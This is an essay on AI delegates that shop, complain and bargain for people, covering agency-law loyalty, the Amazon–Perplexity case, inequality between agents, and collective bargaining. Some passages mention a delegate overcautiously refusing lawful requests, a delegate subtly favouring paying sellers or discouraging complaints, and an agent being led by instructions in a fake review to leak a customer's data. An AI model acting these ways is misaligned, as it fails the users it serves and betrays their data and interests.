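Lawyers, brokers and company directors have similar opportunities to profit at the expense of the people they serve, and the law restrains them with a duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai explain that under agency law, everything an agent does within the relationship must be for the principal's benefit. Suppose you send an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. The agent may not charge you $10,000 and keep the difference, even though you were willing to pay that much. This duty would suit AI delegates because it covers cases that nobody thought to mention in the instructions.

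But software cannot agree to serve someone, and a court cannot fine it. *Who Does Your AI Work For* (Erickson, 2026) suggests placing the duty on the companies that design and deploy AI systems. They would have to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, protect what users tell them, and put users' interests ahead of engagement. For example, a company whose chatbot advises on small-business loans would have to disclose that it takes money from payday lenders. The 450-dollar purchase would be a breach unless the user had knowingly accepted the arrangement.

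This duty would give users a claim against the provider, but few people would sue over 25 dollars, even if they found out. Disclosure may not help much either. Kapoor and colleagues mention cookie banners as an example of ineffective regulation, and people could learn to ignore conflict-of-interest notices in the same way. A ban on undisclosed payments from sellers, backed by regular audits, would probably protect users better than a right to sue.

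A duty to act in people's best interests might also make delegates paternalistic. In Erickson's example, an overprotective agent might refuse to tell a user which vape is best because vaping is unhealthy. Erickson thinks the agent should give the information, perhaps with a warning, and refuse only in egregious cases. How protective it should be could depend on how severe and likely the harm is, and on whether it affects other people.

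This leaves a lot to the provider's judgement, but that objection is weaker for delegates that buy or book things. Doctors have to judge what is good for a patient, whereas agency law also requires agents to obey their principals. A shopping delegate could therefore warn its principal once and then place the order, as long as it is lawful. Paternalism is a greater danger when people confide in a chatbot about their health or state of mind, because its role is then closer to a doctor's.

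The policy researcher Séb Krier describes the limits on loyalty as nested. The law sets the outer limit, the provider's terms set a narrower one, and the user directs the delegate within both. The legal limit is easy to defend, since a delegate that commits fraud for its principal harms other people. The provider's terms are harder to defend. A provider may reasonably forbid its system to write threats, but it could also forbid it to help users move to a competitor. A duty of loyalty would be most useful here, because it would restrict the terms providers may set.

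### Amazon against Perplexity

Even a loyal delegate is of little use if the services people need refuse to deal with it. US courts have begun to decide whether services may refuse, in a case about Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and place orders.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers, breaking the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California anti-hacking law. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

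On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She relied on *Power Ventures*, a case about a company that kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. On this reading, an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from the user. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

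The appeal depended on who enters Amazon's computers. At the hearing, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. The opinion of 4 August rejected that view. According to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The user's own computer, not Perplexity's servers, connects to Amazon.

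The judges therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of AI agents to criminal liability, and applied the rule that courts should read unclear criminal laws narrowly. The California claim failed for largely the same reasons. Judge Milan Smith added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon asked a larger panel of judges to review the ruling, but on 10 September the court rejected its latest attempt and left the ruling in place.

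The ruling protects Perplexity more than it protects Perplexity's users. The judges limited it to the anti-hacking laws and the facts of the case, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's analysis, asks how the ruling affects users. If they are the ones accessing the site, Amazon may be able to bring claims against them instead, and could presumably also close their accounts.

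Amazon soon turned to its terms of service. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told Muse's users that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. It also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, points out that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of the shop. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. A victory over Amazon would give customers another agent to choose from, but that agent might not be loyal to them, because Meta is itself one of the largest platform companies.

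### A right to delegate

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) propose principles for deciding such disputes. They wrote in July, before the appeal ruling, when the law seemed to be moving towards requiring agents to have permission from both the user and the platform. The Ninth Circuit has since made that requirement much less likely under hacking law, but platforms can still ban agents by contract.

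The principle of delegation is that people who are entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to do so through an agent. The agent exercises the user's right, not a right of its own, much as a relative may make medical decisions for an unconscious patient. Pattison and colleagues argue that platforms' existing bans on sharing accounts with other people don't justify refusing agents, because a human borrower gets something they might otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent gains nothing for itself. The agent's provider may gain, however, by earning fees or learning from what the agent sees. Pattison and colleagues would treat gathering training data on the side as a breach of the user's mandate.

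Transparency would require platforms to disclose which agents they restrict and why, and agents to identify themselves and prove that a user had authorised them. An agent would not have to name its user on sites that people may visit anonymously. Amazon's complaint about unidentified agents would be fair under this principle, but Amazon would need another reason to exclude an agent that identified itself.

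Under the principle of proportional restriction, a platform could restrict agents only in response to a concrete risk, by the least restrictive means that works, and only if the restriction did more good than harm. Fraud, overloaded servers and threats to privacy would qualify as reasons, but a wish to protect the platform's own agent from competition would not. Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising revenue would qualify either, since people may lawfully use ad blockers.

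Platforms can reasonably argue that agents are expensive to serve. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single request can generate twenty times the traffic of a human visitor. By one estimate, programs that collect training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025, and a platform that cannot tell the two apart has a reason to block both. Agents also create a security risk, because one that holds a customer's login can leak that customer's data if it follows instructions in a fake review. But platforms could deal with much of this without banning every agent, by limiting traffic, charging fees and asking customers to confirm payments.

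Platforms also argue that they own their sites and need not help competitors. American antitrust law mostly supports them, since the Supreme Court affirmed in *Trinko* (2004) that companies generally have no duty to aid rivals. A general right to delegate would therefore probably require new legislation. Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on access for AI agents in June 2026. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, could use its existing powers against platforms that secretly block agents.

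### When a few companies supply the models

A right to use any delegate is worth less if most delegates run on models from the same few companies. The most faithful model in Liu's test came from Google, and the runner-up from OpenAI. Both are open-weight, so people who have downloaded them can keep using them even if the companies stop releasing new versions. But a loyal, outdated delegate may do badly in negotiations against newer ones. Kapoor and colleagues also expect licences from Google and Meta to prohibit agents that draw revenue away from their platforms, and they note that Chinese developers must follow the Communist Party's rules.

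Small acts of disloyalty can add up to serious harm when many people's delegates run on the same model. Suppose ten million people have such delegates, and the model costs each of them 25 dollars a month by favouring certain sellers. Hardly anyone would notice, but together they would lose 3 billion dollars a year. A slight tendency to discourage people from complaining or joining a campaign would be just as hard to notice, and could weaken the public's collective influence.

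Auditors could find biases that individual users would miss. They could adapt Liu's method and offer a delegate the same products many times, changing only which seller has a deal with the provider. They would need access to the version people use, and would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the delegate.

Competition could also give model suppliers a reason to serve users faithfully, if users could move their delegate's memory and instructions to another model. But switching would achieve little if the other suppliers had made similar deals with sellers or given in to the same government. A duty of loyalty would then have to bind the companies that supply the models as well as those that sell the delegates.

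## Do AI delegates narrow the gap between individuals and institutions?

A bank has lawyers on its staff, and a company that lets a thousand flats negotiates leases every week. Their customers and tenants usually face them alone, because a lawyer would charge more than 200 dollars to contest a 200-dollar fee. A loyal AI delegate could give everyone the kind of help that only the rich could afford before.

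Economists who hope that AI delegates will narrow the gap point to transaction costs, the costs of finding other parties, agreeing terms and enforcing the agreement. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, note that these costs come largely from human work, such as comparing prices and negotiating contracts, which AI could do very cheaply. People could then pursue matters that are not worth the trouble today. Delegates could also make up for inexperience. A family buys a home perhaps once a decade, from professionals who sell homes every day, and a delegate with knowledge of millions of past sales would make the negotiation more even. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, imagines a future in which AI agents are people's "faithful representatives".

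The best human lawyers and brokers are expensive partly because they are scarce. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a bank and its customer could in principle use the same delegate. But Shahidi and colleagues add that if delegates perform better with more computing power, their price could rise with the stakes. The rich could then still buy an advantage, at least until extra computing power stops helping.

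### Complaints and lawsuits

People already use AI in disputes with institutions. Americans can complain about a lender or credit bureau to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, and the company has to respond. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran detection software on 1.13 million of these complaints. The share probably written with AI rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8 percent in March 2024. Companies granted relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, for 49 percent of the complaints probably written with AI, compared with 40 percent of those probably written without it.

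Some of this difference could come from the kind of people who use AI. To isolate the effect of AI, Shin and colleagues used how many households in each neighbourhood had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted the use of AI, but neither had predicted relief before ChatGPT existed. They estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. People who used it also seem to have been less likely to succeed without it. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) similarly reports slightly more use of AI in complaints from areas with lower levels of education.

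The gain seems to come at least partly from better presentation. In three experiments, 1,010 people played the part of complaint handlers and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to offer compensation. Complaints that ChatGPT had edited without changing the facts scored about 0.3 points higher, or 0.17 points when the edited and unedited versions were equally long. Such editing could help people who struggle to write a formal letter. But part of the advantage may disappear once everyone's letters are polished, and Shin and colleagues expect companies to adapt. They also mention appeals against health insurers' refusals, where a clear account matters, but these appeals also depend on medical evidence.

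AI has probably also led more people to go to court without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, and found that the share of plaintiffs who represented themselves rose from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 percent afterwards. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compared other litigants with prisoners, who presumably have much less access to AI. By 2025, self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more among the other litigants, or by 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends.

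These plaintiffs do not seem to win more often with AI. Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI writing in complaints from two large categories, one of them civil rights. Complaints with these signs cited more legal sources and came more often from first-time plaintiffs. But 61 percent of these complaints were dismissed, compared with 54 percent of the others, and the plaintiffs were no more likely to win. The dismissal rate may be higher because AI encouraged people with weak cases to sue, not because it made complaints worse. The method also misses plaintiffs who edited an AI draft until it sounded like their own writing.

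A clear letter may be enough to get a refund from a complaint handler, but plaintiffs in court have to show that the facts meet a legal standard, usually against the other side's lawyer. AI is still unreliable at longer legal work. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that publishes legal-AI benchmarks, cite another organisation's October 2026 test in which the best model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks.

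Their model of the decision to sue shows how AI can help a person and still take pressure off an institution. Suppose a lawyer charges 9,000 dollars and wins 60 percent of cases, while a person without a lawyer wins 30 percent and spends 3,000 dollars' worth of time on drafting. It then makes sense to sue alone over claims worth between 10,000 and 20,000 dollars, give up smaller claims, and hire a lawyer for larger ones. If AI cuts the cost of drafting to 600 dollars but doesn't improve the odds, the range for suing alone widens to between 2,000 and 28,000 dollars.

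Someone with a claim of 5,000 dollars now sues instead of giving up, so the defendant pays 1,500 dollars on average instead of nothing. Someone with a claim of 25,000 dollars now sues without a lawyer. The plaintiff is 900 dollars better off on average, because the savings on legal fees outweigh the lower chance of winning, but the defendant's average payment falls from 15,000 to 7,500 dollars.

So far, most of the extra plaintiffs seem to be people who would not otherwise have sued. Cohen-Sasson counts about 2,300 more self-represented cases per quarter, while cases with lawyers fell by only about 1,000, partly because of a decline that began before ChatGPT. Clients also still pay for expensive lawyers. According to Zhang and colleagues, revenue at the largest American law firms grew by 13 percent in 2025, although their lawyers billed hardly any more hours.

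### Delegates that bargain with each other

A person's delegate may increasingly have to deal with another delegate, which could be more capable. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in December 2025, when 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude trade their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what negotiating style. Each person's agent had 100 dollars to spend, and it posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

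Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the participants later met to exchange the goods. Participants answered a survey about the results before they learned which market was real and how the four differed.

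Participants made about two more deals in the mixed markets when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of 20 dollars. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for 38 dollars, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for 65. Telling a model to bargain hard had no significant effect on the outcome, so participants could not make up for a weak model that way.

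People with the weaker agent hardly seemed to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku's bad purchases and bad sales could have cancelled out in the average. But participants weren't significantly more satisfied with Opus's deals either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 their result with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, a moderate difference may have gone undetected.

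The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded cheap items with colleagues, and Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive. They may have cared less about a few dollars than a tenant cares about the rent. No agent represented a business that bargains professionally, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a customer's agent would negotiate against an insurer's.

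In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated bargaining between consumers and merchants. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller of electronics, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from a fifth below the wholesale cost to a fifth above the retail price. As a baseline, a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargained against itself. When one of three weaker models replaced it as the buyer, the buyer paid between 1 and 2 percent more. When a weaker model replaced it as the seller, the seller took in between 7 and 14 percent less.

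Weak buyers lost a smaller share of the price here than in Project Deal, probably because both sides knew the retail price, a reference point that a broken bike lacks. Still, a 2 percent loss on a 400,000-dollar home would be 8,000 dollars.

The seller's model also affected the discount more than the buyer's model did. When GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator, was the seller, changing the buyer's model shifted the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. Changing the seller's model while GPT-3.5 was the buyer shifted it by up to 14.9 points. Since companies are usually the sellers when they deal with individuals, the company's choice of model could matter more than the customer's.

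Weak models also made obvious mistakes. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with less than 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyer agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. Zhu and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and today's cheap models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But sellers will have better models too, so the gap between a cheap agent and an expensive one may remain.

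### When institutions answer with AI

The studies of complaints and lawsuits cover a period when individuals could adopt AI faster than institutions could respond. Shin and colleagues think companies probably weren't systematically screening complaints for AI use by early 2024. As more people use delegates, companies will have more reason to respond with their own AI.

Suppose a customer's chance of winning an appeal against an insurer equals the customer's share of the total work on the case. A customer who spends two hours against the insurer's eight wins 20 percent of the time. AI then lets customers produce in a few minutes an appeal that used to take ten hours, and three times as many people appeal. Later the insurer adopts AI too and does five times as much work on each case.

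| Stage | Customer's work per appeal (hours without AI) | Insurer's work per appeal (hours without AI) | Customer's chance | Appeals per month | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 2 | 8 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Customers use AI | 10 | 8 | 56% | 3,000 | 1,667 |
| Both sides use AI | 10 | 40 | 20% | 3,000 | 600 |

Once both sides use AI, a customer with a delegate has the same chance of winning an appeal as before. The public still gains, since 600 people win each month instead of 200. But the insurer may not be willing to pay out three times as much. If it fights harder until only 200 appeals succeed, the chance falls to about 7 percent. Even if it fights no harder, people who write their own appeals win less than 5 percent of the time, because their two hours of work now count against the insurer's forty.

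The example is bleak because it assumes that effort alone decides an appeal, when facts matter too. An appeal that points out a missing medical record is worth making however much AI the insurer has. The arms race is worst where presentation or persistence decides the outcome.

The higher volume is also a problem for institutions that want to treat people fairly. Cohen-Sasson warns that people may adopt AI faster than courts can adapt to the extra work of screening cases. Longer delays would mostly hurt plaintiffs who urgently need the money and help defendants who can afford to wait.

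Institutions also lose information when effort no longer shows how much a person cares. Suppose a town wants to close a library that matters a great deal to 100 residents and a little to 5,000 others. If writing to the council takes an evening, perhaps only the 100 write, and the council learns that they care enough to spend the time. If delegates write for everyone, the council receives 5,100 equally passionate letters. It then knows how many people object, but not which of them would suffer most. But the old signal was biased, because it left out people who cared but had no free evening.

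Shahidi and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where AI makes customised cover letters so easy to write that employers may receive too many applications to pick the right candidate. They expect platforms to make such actions harder again, for example by charging for each post. But people's willingness to pay a fee depends on their wealth as well as their commitment, since 20 dollars means little to one person and a day's food to another. Another idea is proof of personhood, where people show they are unique human beings, for example with an iris scan. This would stop one person from posing as thousands, but it would not show how much each person cares. An equal ration might do so. If residents could each send the council only five letters a year, a letter about the library would use a fifth of anyone's ration, whatever their wealth.

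### Unequal delegates

Some people will have more or better delegates than others. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides these differences into availability, quality and quantity. Availability includes price, whether an agent works in someone's language, and whether that person knows how to use it. Quality includes intelligence, speed, reliability and access to tools such as databases and payment systems. An agent's disposition also matters, since an aggressive one may do well in negotiations but badly in customer service.

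Differences in the number of agents people can use are less familiar from earlier technologies. Sharp and colleagues compare using many agents at once to directing a workforce. A large landlord could have an agent examine each of a thousand deposits for possible deductions, while each tenant has a single agent. But they also cite research showing that additional agents add little if they are very similar, because their work overlaps. Having many agents may therefore help the landlord fight a thousand disputes at once without giving it much advantage in any one of them, and a tenant with one good delegate could do reasonably well.

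Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have basic agents, but they expect large differences to remain in the most valuable uses. People with few alternatives would rely on their agents most, and would suffer most if an agent failed or its provider withdrew it. But they could also gain the most, because an agent that fills in forms and looks for unclaimed benefits removes paperwork that burdens people with low incomes most.

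### Ways to narrow the gap

One proposal, "universal basic agency", would entitle every citizen to a capable agent. The argument is that agents help with almost any aim a person might have, so a just society should ensure everyone can use one. Sharp and colleagues leave open how good the agents must be, and whether governments should provide them directly or subsidise private ones.

A public agent could reach people who would never buy one. But governments have a mixed record with digital services, and a single provider could weaken competition and make it hard to switch. The agent would also have a conflict of interest whenever someone wanted to contest a decision by the government that ran it. This conflict would be smaller if an independent body with guaranteed funding ran the agent, on the model of legal aid.

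Vouchers would let people choose a private delegate and leave it if it served them badly. But a voucher with a fixed value would become less effective as institutions spent more. In the insurance example, a voucher that paid for ten hours of work would keep the customer's chance at 20 percent if the insurer still put in forty hours, but the chance would fall to 11 percent if the insurer put in eighty. Basic agents and vouchers are therefore most useful where nobody is working against the user, such as when someone is entitled to a benefit but has never applied.

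A marketplace or tribunal could also match agents of similar ability, or supply both sides with the same model. Some small-claims courts already bar lawyers for a similar reason. A mismatch can affect prices considerably. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, though the items may have differed. But equal models don't give both sides equal information, and the sellers in the simulation by Zhu and colleagues always knew something the buyers didn't. Matching would also be hard to enforce outside a venue that runs both agents, because a company could plan its strategy with a strong model and send a weaker one to negotiate.

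Disclosing the quality of agents would be cheaper, and Project Deal suggests that people need this information because they may not notice when their agent does badly. Regulators could publish how free and premium agents perform on the same standard tasks, a gap that Sharp and colleagues suggest measuring. But providers might tune their agents to the test, and people who learned that their agent was weak would still have to pay for a better one. Publishing what other customers paid may help more. If a known retail price protected weak buyers in the simulation, published prices could also protect people who can't afford a premium agent.

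Regulators could also make outcomes depend less on who has the better delegate. Shin and colleagues suggest auditing whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike, however well people present them, and building AI writing help into the official complaint form. Regulators could go further and require a bank that admits a mistake in one case to correct it for every affected customer, including those who never complained. Otherwise, the bank can refund people whose delegates object and keep charging everyone else, unless its customers find a way to act together.

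## Can AI help large groups of people bargain and act together?

A bank that charges an unfair fee loses little if one customer leaves, but it may drop the fee if 10,000 customers threaten to leave together. Tenants, workers and residents of a polluted town have similar leverage but often fail to use it, because organising thousands of people is expensive and each person has a reason to let the others do the work. AI delegates could make organising much cheaper, but they may not stop people from leaving the work to others.

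### Free-riding and conditional pledges

Suppose a factory pollutes a town of 10,000 residents, and a campaign for cleaner air is raising money for lawyers and engineers. Every 10 dollars it receives creates 30 dollars of benefit, spread evenly across the town. If every resident gives 10 dollars, each gets cleaner air worth 30 dollars. But each resident gets back only 0.3 cents of benefit from their own 10 dollars, so they are better off keeping the money whatever their neighbours do. Economists call this free-riding. It is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all acted, but each person does better by leaving it to others.

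Many people give anyway, out of decency or because their neighbours would notice if they didn't. An AI delegate told to look after someone's money might give less, so leaving such decisions to it could even make free-riding worse.

An assurance contract makes each pledge conditional on other people's pledges. Suppose residents need 80,000 dollars for a clean air campaign, and each pledge of 10 dollars becomes binding only if 8,000 residents make one. Nobody risks paying for a campaign that never starts. But a resident who expects 8,000 others to pledge can still get the cleaner air without paying, and a resident who expects the campaign to fail has no reason to pledge.

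*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) proposes that if a fundraising campaign fails, the people who pledged should receive a bonus. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a project that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur offers to carry it out if all ten pay $80. Otherwise, those who pledged get their money back plus a bonus of, say, $5. If the other nine pledge, the tenth person gains $20 by pledging and nothing by refusing. If someone else refuses, a pledge earns $5. Pledging is better in both cases, so everyone pledges and the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus.

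Cato Unbound reports an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which these contracts increased the supply of public goods. Ordinary crowdfunding, which uses assurance contracts without a bonus, has raised billions of dollars for local projects, but most campaigns fail. In *Better Crowdfunding*, Tabarrok blames the contract itself, because people who would give if others did can easily misjudge what others will do.

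The example with ten people depends on the entrepreneur knowing that every one of them values the project at more than 80 dollars. In a town of 10,000, some residents won't care about the air, so the campaign has to be able to succeed without them, which lets others free-ride too. Suppose each resident has an 80 percent chance of pledging and the threshold is 8,000. Any one pledge then has about a 1 percent chance of deciding the outcome, so the bonus would have to be almost 10 dollars to make pledging worthwhile. The campaign would narrowly fail about half the time, and the organiser would then owe nearly 80,000 dollars in bonuses.

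For similar reasons, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* finds that an organiser's profit grows only with the square root of the number of people, so a hundred times as many people would bring in only ten times the profit. The post suggests that advanced AI could help by predicting more accurately how much each person values a project. The organiser could then approach only those who value it enough, but would need to know a great deal about them.

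Thresholds can also protect people from retaliation. A landlord may refuse to renew the lease of one tenant who complains, but can hardly replace 600 tenants at once. American workers who want a union already use a similar method. If at least 30 percent of them sign cards, the federal labour board can hold an election without telling the employer who signed. AI could run such drives for people who have no organiser. It could find tenants of the same landlord, answer their questions, and reveal their names only when enough have joined.

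Officers who want to stage a coup have a similar problem. Each might join if enough others did, but whoever asks first risks arrest. A secret pledge with a threshold would remove much of that risk. A pledge service would be less useful to plotters if it published the purpose of every pledge and hid only the names. This would still protect the tenants, but plotters could run their own software.

### Putting a price on pollution

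Suppose the factory now wants to expand. This would earn it $1 million a year and do $800,000 of harm. Of the 10,000 residents, 9,900 would lose $50 each, and the other 100, who have asthma, would lose $3,050 each.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle such conflicts by bargaining. His paper *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) is the origin of the Coase theorem: if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the most valuable outcome whoever has the legal right at the start. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory can pay them 900,000 dollars for their consent, and both sides gain. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents would have to pay it at least 1 million dollars to stop, which is more than clean air is worth to them. The factory expands in both cases, but the residents get 900,000 dollars a year only if the right is theirs.

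But bargaining costs money. If it costs 30 dollars to find each resident, explain the offer and sign a contract, the total is 300,000 dollars. The deal creates only 200,000 dollars of value, so it isn't worth making. In *The Swedes Get It Right*, Friedman concludes from Coase's argument that the real problem is transaction costs rather than the harm some people's actions do to others.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier expects AI agents to remove most of these costs. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In his version of the factory case, the agents of 10,000 residents band together almost instantly, like a "powerful digital union", and name a single price for accepting more pollution. If organising cost 30 cents per resident, the total for the town in our example would be 3,000 dollars, and the deal would again be worth making.

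Agents could also make agreements too small for people to bother with. A delivery lorry's agent could pay a fee to the residents of a street where a child has asthma, or choose another route if that is cheaper. In an emergency, the residents' agents could waive the fee. Krier prefers such bargains to uniform rules because they can reflect how much each person minds.

Krier accepts that bargaining cannot settle who should have the right in the first place. He would start from the rights courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. These starting rights matter a lot for people who are losing influence. Residents with a right to clean air can refuse consent to pollution, but those without one can only offer money to stop it, and they will have less money if AI displaces them from their jobs. Pooling agents helps people use the leverage they have, but does not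 give leverage to people with nothing to withhold.

Bargaining also gives more weight to the wishes of the rich. Krier's example is a poor farmer who accepts a low price for the right to pollute because he needs the cash. A factory looking for the lowest price would therefore tend to choose a poor district, even if its smoke damaged people's lungs just as much there. The residents would at least get paid, which often doesn't happen today. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier suggests equal votes instead of payments, but somebody still has to decide which matters to settle by vote and which by payment.

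If every resident must agree, any of them can hold out for an enormous payment. To prevent this, Krier proposes a bargaining club. Members privately enter the least they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone is paid the same price, so Krier argues that exaggerating would not increase anyone's payment and could prevent the deal. This works less well when some people suffer far more than others, as in the town.

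| How the club pays its members | Factory's bill | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the highest minimum, 3,050 dollars | 30.5 million dollars | The factory gives up |
| Everyone gets an equal share of 900,000 dollars | 900,000 dollars | Each resident with asthma is 2,960 dollars worse off |
| Everyone gets the minimum they enter | 800,000 dollars if all are honest | Everyone has a reason to exaggerate |

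Krier also suggests charging people a regular percentage of the price they name, which would make exaggeration expensive. But at 5 percent, a resident with asthma would pay about 150 dollars a year for reporting the harm truthfully, while most neighbours would pay 2.50. Another proposal would make any group that blocks a project compensate the people who lose out as a result. This would discourage obstruction, but it would also weaken the right to refuse, which gave the residents their leverage.

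### Why good deals fail even when talking is free

People can gain by misstating what a deal is worth to them, and making negotiation easier does not change this. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers one buyer and one seller who each know only their own value for an object. Either can walk away, nobody subsidises the deal, and neither can be sure in advance that the buyer values the object more. The paper proves that under these conditions no bargaining procedure leads to a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

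Suppose a buyer and a seller are bargaining over a used bicycle, and each is equally likely to value it at anything from 0 to 100 dollars. Both name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two prices. A seller who values the bicycle at 40 dollars does best to ask for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 does best to offer about 48. They fail to trade, although a sale would have created 20 dollars of value.

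With this procedure, the two trade only if the buyer values the bicycle at least 25 dollars more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure does better on average. This one misses about 44 percent of worthwhile deals, but they are the least valuable ones, so only 16 percent of the possible gains are lost. An outsider could pay the two sides enough to make every worthwhile deal happen, but the subsidy would average about 17 dollars per negotiation, as much as all the gains from trade.

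The proof covers every possible procedure, so it still applies when the negotiators are faster or cleverer. A loyal delegate would misstate how much the person it represents values a deal whenever doing so helped that person. A provider could build delegates that refuse to lie, but people could then give their own delegates a false figure.

Garratt and Pycia reply in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the theorem depends on how people value money. A buyer and a seller can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough, and Garratt and Pycia find that this can happen with realistic assumptions. So the theorem may exaggerate the problem for two-party trade.

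The problem is worse for large groups. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's consent, where each person's value for the proposal is private and independent of the others'. As the group grows, the probability that it agrees to a worthwhile proposal falls to zero. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows the proposal is worthwhile.

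*Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) helps to explain why, using a factory case much like ours. A resident who overstates the harm by 100 dollars gets 100 dollars more if the deal succeeds, and hardly affects whether it does. But if all 10,000 residents do this, their claims rise from 800,000 to 1.8 million dollars, and the factory gives up on the deal. If the factory has the right to pollute and residents must pay it to stop, the residents understate the harm instead and raise too little money. Both problems get worse in larger groups, because each person's claim has less effect on the outcome.

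Ordinary markets work better as they grow. Gresik and Satterthwaite explain that a single trader in a large market has almost no effect on the price, and so gains nothing by misstating how much they value a good. Buyers can also turn to other sellers if one holds out, but a single holdout can block a group decision that needs unanimous consent. AI agents should therefore be much better at helping thousands of people trade than at helping them agree on one decision.

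Neeman's remedy is to split the right. If the factory may run at up to half its capacity and needs consent for more, residents don't know whether they will be selling permission for more pollution or paying for less. Exaggerating helps them if they sell but hurts them if they pay. But the split has to be precise. In an example with fifteen residents, the factory's share must lie between 53.1 and 53.8 percent, and with slightly different preferences no split works. Compulsory arbitration is more robust, because nobody can veto the result. Neeman shows that, under some further assumptions, the coercion it requires becomes negligible as the group grows.

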